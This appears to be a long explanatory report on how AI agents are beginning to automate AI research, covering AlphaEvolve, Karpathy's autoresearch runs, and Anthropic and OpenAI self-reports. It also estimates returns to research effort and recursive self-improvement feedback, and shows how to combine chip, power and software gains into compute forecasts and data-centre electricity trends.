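The 1% saving is also small compared with other progress in training. If the computation needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, it falls 1% about every three days. The faster kernel raises utilisation without changing the number of FLOP, so it counts as better use of hardware. The larger saving may be in engineering time, since Google DeepMind reports that optimising a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work.

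A follow-up a year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), describes the system as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. One of its circuit designs is now part of their silicon. AlphaEvolve also took two days to find better rules for what a cache should discard, work that had previously taken people months. In Google's Spanner database, it reduced the amount of data written to storage for each request by 20%. The follow-up gives no new figure for Gemini's training time and none for the energy saved by the TPU circuit.

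Some outside users report much larger gains. Klarna, a payments company, doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces train and run about four times as fast. Google's engineers had probably already removed most of the easy inefficiencies from Gemini's code. All these figures come from Google or its customers.

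### Karpathy's autoresearch runs

In March 2026 Karpathy tried a simpler loop, which he called autoresearch, on his nanochat program. An AI coding agent edited the training script, trained a small model for up to five minutes and measured the model's error on text it had not seen. The agent kept each change that reduced the error and undid the others.

Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Karpathy then applied all 20 to a model with twice as many layers. The time to match GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, according to *The Dawn of Autonomous ML*, a newsletter article. Karpathy had already tuned the program by hand, so the agent found savings that an expert had missed. For comparison, the switch to the ClimbMix dataset a few days earlier had cut the time by 27%.

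The changes also worked in the larger model, which is encouraging because changes that help in a five-minute test can stop helping in longer runs. But both models are tiny by commercial standards.

The nanoGPT speedrun, where people have competed for two years, has been harder for agents to improve. METR gave six AI models a record-holding program from March 2026 and budgets of up to $10,000. The models have made only small contributions so far, according to The Decoder. Human progress is now slow too. METR estimates that each 1% speed-up took people about 16 hours, or roughly $2,500 of work, most of it on ideas that failed.

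The company Prime Intellect ran about 10,000 speedrun experiments with AI agents. It found that the agents were very good at tuning settings and combining known methods, but struggled to produce new ideas and needed new human records to keep improving. One agent sometimes spent hours adjusting the same few settings.

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that does R&D to a robot that picks only the low-hanging apples. In their model, agents quickly improve a program that nobody has optimised, then slow down unless a more capable agent can find harder improvements or a new human idea creates a new set of possible improvements.

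### A 52-fold speed-up on training code

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports a much larger gain. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks Claude to make the program run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up.

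The size of the speed-up depends on how inefficient the original program is. If the number of operations and their format stay the same, a 52-fold speed-up is possible only when the original program uses less than 2% of the chip's rated speed. Companies tune the code for frontier training runs much more carefully. Perfect code could speed up training at most 4.8-fold at 21% utilisation, as in the Beam pretraining run, and at most 1.7-fold at 60%.

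Anthropic warns against reading the result as a real-world training speed-up. The comparison between models is more informative because they all faced the same task. It shows a large improvement at optimising code towards a fixed goal, the kind of work that AlphaEvolve and autoresearch also do.

### How much research AI leads

The evidence that AI does a large share of research is all self-reported, mainly by Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic has published several measures.

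| Measure | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of merged code that Claude wrote | Over 80% in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025 | Counts lines, whatever their value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level in the second quarter of 2026 | Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates productivity |
| Output with Mythos Preview compared with no AI | 4 times, the median answer of 130 research staff | Staff were guessing, and Anthropic expects the true figure to be lower |
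| Share of AI research and development that Claude led | 26% in August 2026 | Anthropic's own models rated the work |

Anthropic also tested research judgement. It chose 129 moments from real sessions at which a researcher had gone off course, and it asked Claude models what to do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's in 64% of cases, compared with 51% for the best model of November 2025. But when Anthropic instead chose 127 moments at which the researcher's move was already strong, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

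In one project, Claude agents designed every experiment themselves to study whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 combined hours of work, using about $18,000 of computation. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

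Despite these figures, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that it had found no sustained doubling of its rate of progress. Amdahl's law shows how both can be true. If writing code takes up 40% of the work on a new model and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job becomes only 1.5 times as fast. Code review has become a bottleneck at Anthropic because engineers now produce code faster than people can review it.

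OpenAI also reported in September that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set priorities, and they had to intervene in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour agent tasks.

A chart in OpenAI's report, which Willison (2026) reproduces, shows that the median researcher's spending on coding agents rose from about $50 a day in April to $150 in June and $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the last jump came when staff gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. The spending shows that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research and doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

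### Returns to research effort

Better software could improve the AI systems that do research, which could then improve the software further. Whether this feedback speeds up over time depends on how quickly ideas become harder to find. The usual measure is the returns to research effort, *r*. Epoch AI defines *r* so that doubling all the research effort so far multiplies software efficiency by 2^r. Efficiency therefore doubles if *r* is 1 and quadruples if *r* is 2.

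To see why 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed number of chips. Let A be software efficiency and S the total research effort so far. By definition, A grows as S^r. If doubling efficiency also doubles the research that the chips can do, the effort added each year is proportional to A, so

yearly growth rate of S = A ÷ S = S^(r − 1)

in suitable units. When *r* is 1, the exponent is zero and the growth rate stays constant. When *r* is greater than 1, the growth rate rises as research accumulates, and when *r* is less than 1, it falls. The table shows how long successive doublings of efficiency would take if the first took 12 months.

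| Returns (r) | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With returns of 2, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within about 41 months. Real progress would reach some limit first, but it could speed up a great deal before then. With returns of 0.5, progress slows even though AI does all the research. Full automation is therefore not enough to accelerate progress, contrary to the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" start an intelligence explosion.

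Published estimates of the returns range from below 1 to above 1. Anson Ho, in the Epoch AI article that defines the measure, notes that they assume software progress of 3-fold a year, but he thinks 10-fold is closer. He expects this correction to raise the estimates several-fold, though by his own definition it would roughly double them, since ln 10 ÷ ln 3 is 2.1. He also thinks the estimates overstate the contribution of research, because part of the measured progress came from using a few scale-dependent methods, such as the Transformer, in increasingly large training runs. On balance, he now considers a software-driven explosion less likely than he did before, but he still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as a 100,000-fold software gain in a year.

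### Experiments need computation

The calculation above assumes that progress depends only on research effort. But researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and having ideas faster does not provide more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites estimates that OpenAI used about 10% of its research computation in 2024 for final training runs and 90% for experiments.

Small experiments can't always replace large ones. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped to pretrain GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations look less useful in small experiments than they are at large scale. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for its key-value cache. When it appeared in 2019, developers tested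 it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only later.

Josephson and colleagues tested several methods on a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Three that help at any size gave a combined compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5, while multi-query attention gave no gain in training. They credit the Transformer with a gain of 10 to 50 in large models. They estimate that methods like it, which need large amounts of computation to show their value, account for perhaps 99% of the total gain so far. If so, even a huge number of AI researchers would struggle to find another without more chips.

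There is little evidence for this. The team tested only one model size, so it took the distinction between the two kinds of method largely from earlier literature. Its main example, the Transformer, is also doubtful, because a researcher with little compute could have seen that it beat the LSTM and that its lead grew with compute. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, as Epoch AI describes them, the Transformer was already 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.

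Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, similarly replies that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. He adds that progress has not slowed even though fewer experiments now come close to the size of the largest training runs. Josephson answers that a leading company's "small" experiment may use hundreds of H100s, far more computing power than most researchers had a few years ago.

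Other replies question whether past progress is a good guide. Developers may have found methods that work best at large scale because their growing budgets made such methods the most useful to look for. With a fixed budget, they might look for different ones. Ho suggests that better data, such as new practice problems for reinforcement learning, may depend less on the size of the training run. Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the most direct attempt to measure whether researchers can make up for a shortage of computation, but their results were inconclusive.

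### An estimate of the feedback today

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors, combines these effects in a single condition. Progress speeds up by itself, with no growth in staff or chips, if

returns to research × effect of AI ability on research × effect of software on AI ability > 1

Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and the inputs to research have both grown about threefold a year. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmark results, which rises about 6.5 points when effective compute grows by a factor of *e* (about 2.7). The middle term therefore has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to make research more than about 15% more productive.

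The actual figure is estimated at about 9% per index point. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made programmers faster, but Anthropic's staff later reported a fourfold gain. The index rose 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is a factor of 4^(1/16), or about 1.09, per point. The left side of the condition is then about 0.56, a little over half of the threshold.

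The result is sensitive to both the staff's estimate and the rate of software progress. The table shows the result for other values of these two inputs, with the remaining assumptions unchanged.

| Software progress per year | If AI doubled research productivity | If AI quadrupled it |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 0.28 | 0.56 |
| 6× | 0.46 | 0.92 |
| 10× | 0.59 | 1.18 |

Only the last value exceeds 1, and it combines two numbers that are probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and the 10-fold rate fits catch-up better than progress at the frontier. The 6.5 may also be too high, because it comes from comparing all models at once, which attributes some of the improvement in methods to computation.

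However, 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing. They cite OpenAI's report in July 2026 that the share of its research computation used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. In METR's note on the paper, two of its authors describe the calculation as a loose first draft and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

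An acceleration could also be brief. Suppose training has two parts that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times as efficient but cannot improve the other. The total cost falls by almost half and then hardly changes, however much more AI improves the first part. Gains also run out quickly where there is little room for improvement, as with utilisation, which cannot exceed 100%.

Progress may also remain narrow. AI systems improve fastest at tasks that can be scored quickly and automatically, such as making code faster or reducing a model's error on a fixed test. Cunningham and colleagues consider near-term acceleration more likely on these tasks than on work whose results are hard to check.

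## Combining chip and software gains in a forecast

A forecaster who combines gains from chips, electricity and training methods needs to list every factor once. The physical computation in a training run is

training FLOP = power × rated FLOP/s per watt × utilisation × training time

Here power is the capacity of the whole cluster (the linked chips that do the training) in watts, so the first two terms multiply to give the cluster's rated speed. Software progress then enters as one more factor:

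effective compute = training FLOP × compute-equivalent gain

Because the factors multiply, their yearly growth rates multiply too. A factor that stays constant has a growth rate of 1.

### Growth of the largest clusters

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on about 500 clusters from 2019 to early 2025 and fits trends to the 57 that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

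| Quantity | Growth per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rated 16-bit performance | 2.5× | 2.4 to 2.7 |
| Power capacity | 2.0× | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Rated performance per watt | 1.34× | 1.25 to 1.43 |

If performance grew 2.5-fold a year and power 2.0-fold, efficiency grew 1.25-fold, which is less than the 1.34-fold the researchers found by fitting efficiency directly. Most of the gap is due to rounding, because the researchers also give a doubling time of 13 months for power, which is 1.9-fold a year, and 2.5 ÷ 1.9 is 1.32. On a logarithmic scale, efficiency supplied about a third of the growth in performance and extra power supplied the rest.

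Both figures are below the 40% a year that Epoch AI found for leading chips, partly because operators take time to install new chips. xAI's Colossus, the fastest known cluster in March 2025, ran on H100s and H200s even though Nvidia had announced the B200 a year earlier. The 40% trend also includes efficient low-power chips such as Meta's MTIA, which are rare in the cluster data. However, a factor of 1.34, or 34% a year, is above the 26–28% that Nvidia's data sheets show at a constant number format.

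The researchers estimate that cooling and other building overheads added 22% to a cluster's power in 2019 and 10% in 2025. This fall improved efficiency by just under 2% a year, so overheads do not explain the shortfall. For most clusters, the researchers also assumed that servers and networking roughly double the power of the chips, so their data could not show whether that ratio changed.

The duration of the ten largest training runs also grew 1.4-fold a year. With constant utilisation, physical training computation would grow 2.5 × 1.4, or 3.5-fold a year. Computation in the largest runs actually grew about 4.2-fold a year. Company-owned clusters account for the difference. Their performance grew 3.0-fold a year when Pilz and colleagues rated each chip in its fastest number format, down to 8 bits, and 3.0 × 1.4 is 4.2.

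Training time cannot keep growing at that rate. By 2030 the largest runs would last 16 months, and a developer would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. A forecast that assumes runs stop getting longer should leave out the factor of 1.4.

### A three-year forecast

Suppose that physical computation grows 2.5-fold a year, with constant utilisation and training time. After three years it has grown 2.5³, or 15.6-fold.

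| Software progress per year | Software gain over three years | Growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 8× | 125× |
| 3× | 27× | 420× |
| 10× | 1,000× | 15,600× |

The highest total is 125 times the lowest, entirely because of the software term. Moving from the bottom to the top of the interval for cluster performance changes each total by a factor of 1.4, as does replacing a chip trend of 26% a year with one of 40%. Even if physical growth could be anywhere from 2-fold to 4.2-fold a year, the three-year totals would differ by a factor of only 9.

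The software range is wide partly because it mixes two definitions. The estimate of 10-fold a year is for catching up with an existing model, while estimates for the frontier are closer to 3- to 6-fold, which gives effective compute growth of 420- to 3,400-fold. The top of that range is still about 8 times the bottom, roughly the same spread that the wide range for physical growth produces.

If power stays constant while chips become 1.34 times as efficient each year and software 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 65-fold in three years. Chips contribute a factor of 2.4 and software a factor of 27.

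Power may well grow more slowly than it has. If the trends continued, the leading cluster in 2030 would need $200 billion of hardware and 9 gigawatts of power, the output of nine nuclear reactors. Pilz and colleagues expect power to be the main constraint and think companies may respond by splitting training runs across several sites. According to Epoch AI, continued scaling would also require the world to build computing capacity faster, when capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year. If power grew 1.5-fold a year instead of doubling, physical computation would grow about 2-fold a year, and the figure in the middle row of the table would fall from 420 to about 220.

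### Four ways to get the total wrong

A forecast can count the gain from a smaller number format twice, once as hardware and once as software. An H100 is rated at 990 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 1,980 with 8-bit ones. If a developer finds a way to train in 8 bits, training might take half the time. A forecaster who uses the 8-bit rating in the hardware term and also counts a twofold software gain for the new method will get a total gain of 4 when the real gain is 2.

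Utilisation and the chip's rating have to refer to the same number format. A run that delivers 800 TFLOP/s per H100 is at 40% of the chip's 8-bit rating but 81% of its 16-bit rating. Pilz and colleagues use 16-bit ratings for their main trend, partly because they do not know when 8-bit training became common. Among company clusters, rating each chip in its fastest format raises calculated growth from 2.7-fold to 3.0-fold a year, which compounds to a 37% higher total after three years.

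Byrnes suspects that Amodei's estimate of software progress mistakenly includes restored utilisation. Suppose a company's cluster becomes 2.5 times as fast each year, and each expansion lowers utilisation from 40% to 30% until engineers restore it. Useful computation then grows 2.5-fold a year. Counting each recovery as a 1.33-fold software gain raises the estimate to 3.3-fold, which makes a three-year forecast 2.4 times too high.

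Extending a scale-dependent gain at its earlier rate overestimates progress if growth in training computation slows or stops. In Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM was proportional to the Transformer's training computation raised to the power of 0.39. If training computation grows 4.2-fold a year, the gain grows 1.75-fold a year without any new ideas, or 5.4-fold over three years. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, the three-year factor is 2.9, and if computation stays constant, the factor is 1.

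**Using a catch-up rate for the frontier.** Suppose today's best model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the computation needed to match it falls tenfold a year. In three years, a follower could match it with 10²³ FLOP, a 1,000-fold reduction. By then, the leader's largest run has grown to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Applying the follower's 1,000-fold gain to that run gives an effective compute of 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If training efficiency at the frontier instead improved threefold a year, effective compute would be 4.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 37 times less.

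### What published forecasts assume

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effects on the economy, calculates effective compute as the available stock of computation multiplied by software efficiency. Software efficiency initially grows 70% a year and hardware efficiency 27.5%. Growth compounds continuously, so these rates amount to increases of about 2.0-fold and 1.3-fold a year. The hardware rate is for computation per dollar, so it cannot simply replace performance per watt in the formula for training FLOP.

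*GATE* also separates existing chips from new ones. Better software makes every chip more useful at once, but better hardware helps only as companies buy it. About 30% of the stock of chips wears out or becomes obsolete each year. The cluster trend describes the fastest new systems, so the average efficiency of chips in use can lag behind it.

Neither efficiency grows at a constant rate in the model. As each approaches a ceiling,

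growth rate = unrestricted rate × (ln ceiling − ln current level) ÷ (ln ceiling − ln starting level)

The parameter list sets the default ceiling for software at 10,000 times the starting level, so the first tenfold gain cuts the growth rate by a quarter. The model also makes new ideas harder to find, which cuts the rate by roughly another half over the same tenfold gain if research spending stays constant. Together, the two effects reduce software growth from 70% to about 25% a year.

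*GATE* starts with a modest rate of software progress, which avoids applying a catch-up rate to the frontier. However, it acknowledges that a single measure of software efficiency doesn't capture how gains vary with the scale of computation. If a simulation slows the growth of training runs, the software term still includes the part of past progress that depended on that growth.

The model also uses different number formats for its starting hardware level and its hardware limit. The starting level is based on an H100's 16-bit rating of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, but the limit is based on an estimate of 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. The paper gives the 16-bit equivalent as 3 × 10¹⁴ but uses the 4-bit figure in its calculation. The limit is therefore about 16 times too high for a 16-bit comparison. This hardly affects a three-year forecast but could matter in simulations that run for decades.

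AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) compares *GATE* with earlier forecasts, including one by Ajeya Cotra. She estimated how much training computation human-level AI would need and converted expected algorithmic progress into equivalent computation. Her median date was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model and *GATE* kept that approach and added the effect of AI systems that speed up research.

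The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts when AI will automate its own development, instead estimates the required effective compute from METR's time horizons, which measure the length of the tasks AI systems can complete by the time people need to do them. The estimate is for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful for programming that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

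Fitting a forecast to past results in this way can make its dates less sensitive to the software rate. In an invented example, time horizons depend only on effective compute and reach the goal in four years on current trends. If physical computation grows 2.5-fold a year and software 3-fold, effective compute must rise 7.5⁴, or about 3,200-fold, to reach the goal. If software progress is 10-fold a year instead, it must rise 25⁴, or about 390,000-fold. The forecast is still four years because effective compute also grows faster.

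The software rate affects the forecast once another term changes. If physical growth falls to 1.5-fold a year, reaching the goal takes 5.4 years with the lower software rate and 4.8 years with the higher one. A forecaster who assumes faster software progress therefore expects a shortage of chips or power to cause less delay.

A forecast fitted to time horizons already includes whatever gains came from reasoning and other post-training, so adding a separate tenfold gain for reasoning would count it twice.

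### Final training runs and experiments

The formula for training FLOP describes one run, but developers use much more computation for experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs were a small share of research computing costs at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The share was about a tenth at OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimated this by comparing reports of the company's total spending with its own estimates of what each released model cost to train. Those estimates leave out the trial runs that prepare for a final run, so these count as experiments.

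Final training runs can account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending. Experiments use chips less fully because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If utilisation is 40% in final runs and 20% in experiments, final runs that receive 10% of the spending on the same chips do about 18% of the useful computation.

For a developer's whole fleet of chips, the calculation therefore needs another factor:

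final-run FLOP = total FLOP × share used for the final run

If the share of a company's computing that goes to final training runs rose from 10% to 20% over three years, those runs would grow an extra 26% a year, nearly as much as better chips contribute. This extra growth would end when the share stopped rising, and a falling share would slow growth. A company's total computing budget is therefore a poor guide to the size of its next training run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computation in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Its final runs need not triple, because the company also uses chips for experiments and for serving customers.

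The effective compute of a finished model includes only the computation used to train it, but an estimate of the cost or electricity needed to develop the model should also include the experiments that found the training method and the failed attempts. If final training runs use a tenth of research computation, a method that cuts their computation by two-thirds reduces the research total by only about 7%.

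### Why total electricity use keeps rising

Developers often use efficiency gains to train a larger model or run more experiments. Since 2019, the power needed for a given level of cluster performance has fallen by about 25% a year, but the leading clusters' power has still doubled annually because companies wanted 2.5 times the performance each year.

The same thing has happened across data centres. The International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports that their electricity demand grew 17% that year, compared with 3% for electricity demand worldwide. Demand from AI-focused data centres rose 50%, according to the energy publication Enlit. If demand from other data centres did not fall, the AI-focused ones accounted for at most about a third of all data centre demand at the start of the year.

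Electricity use rose even though AI became much more efficient:

electricity = number of tasks × energy per task

Enlit, citing the IEA's study, reports that energy per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year. If AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity while each comparable task needed a tenth as much, they would have done about 15 times as much work. That could mean three times as many requests, each needing five times as much computation. The estimate is rough because these data centres also train models, and older chips and models stay in use. But it fits the IEA's explanation that more people are using AI and energy-intensive uses are growing.

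Greater efficiency probably caused some of this growth, since cheaper answers make long reasoning and AI agents affordable. Better models and heavy investment also contributed. Capital spending by five large technology companies exceeded $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects it to rise another 75% in 2026. *Key questions on energy and AI* (Kauf, 2026) points out that these companies now invest more than the world invests in oil and natural gas production.

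When companies want more computation than they can get, they use the chips freed by a more efficient model to serve other users, generate longer answers or run more experiments. Total electricity use then depends mainly on how many chips they can buy and connect to power. Efficiency would reduce the total only if it improved faster than the amount of work grew.
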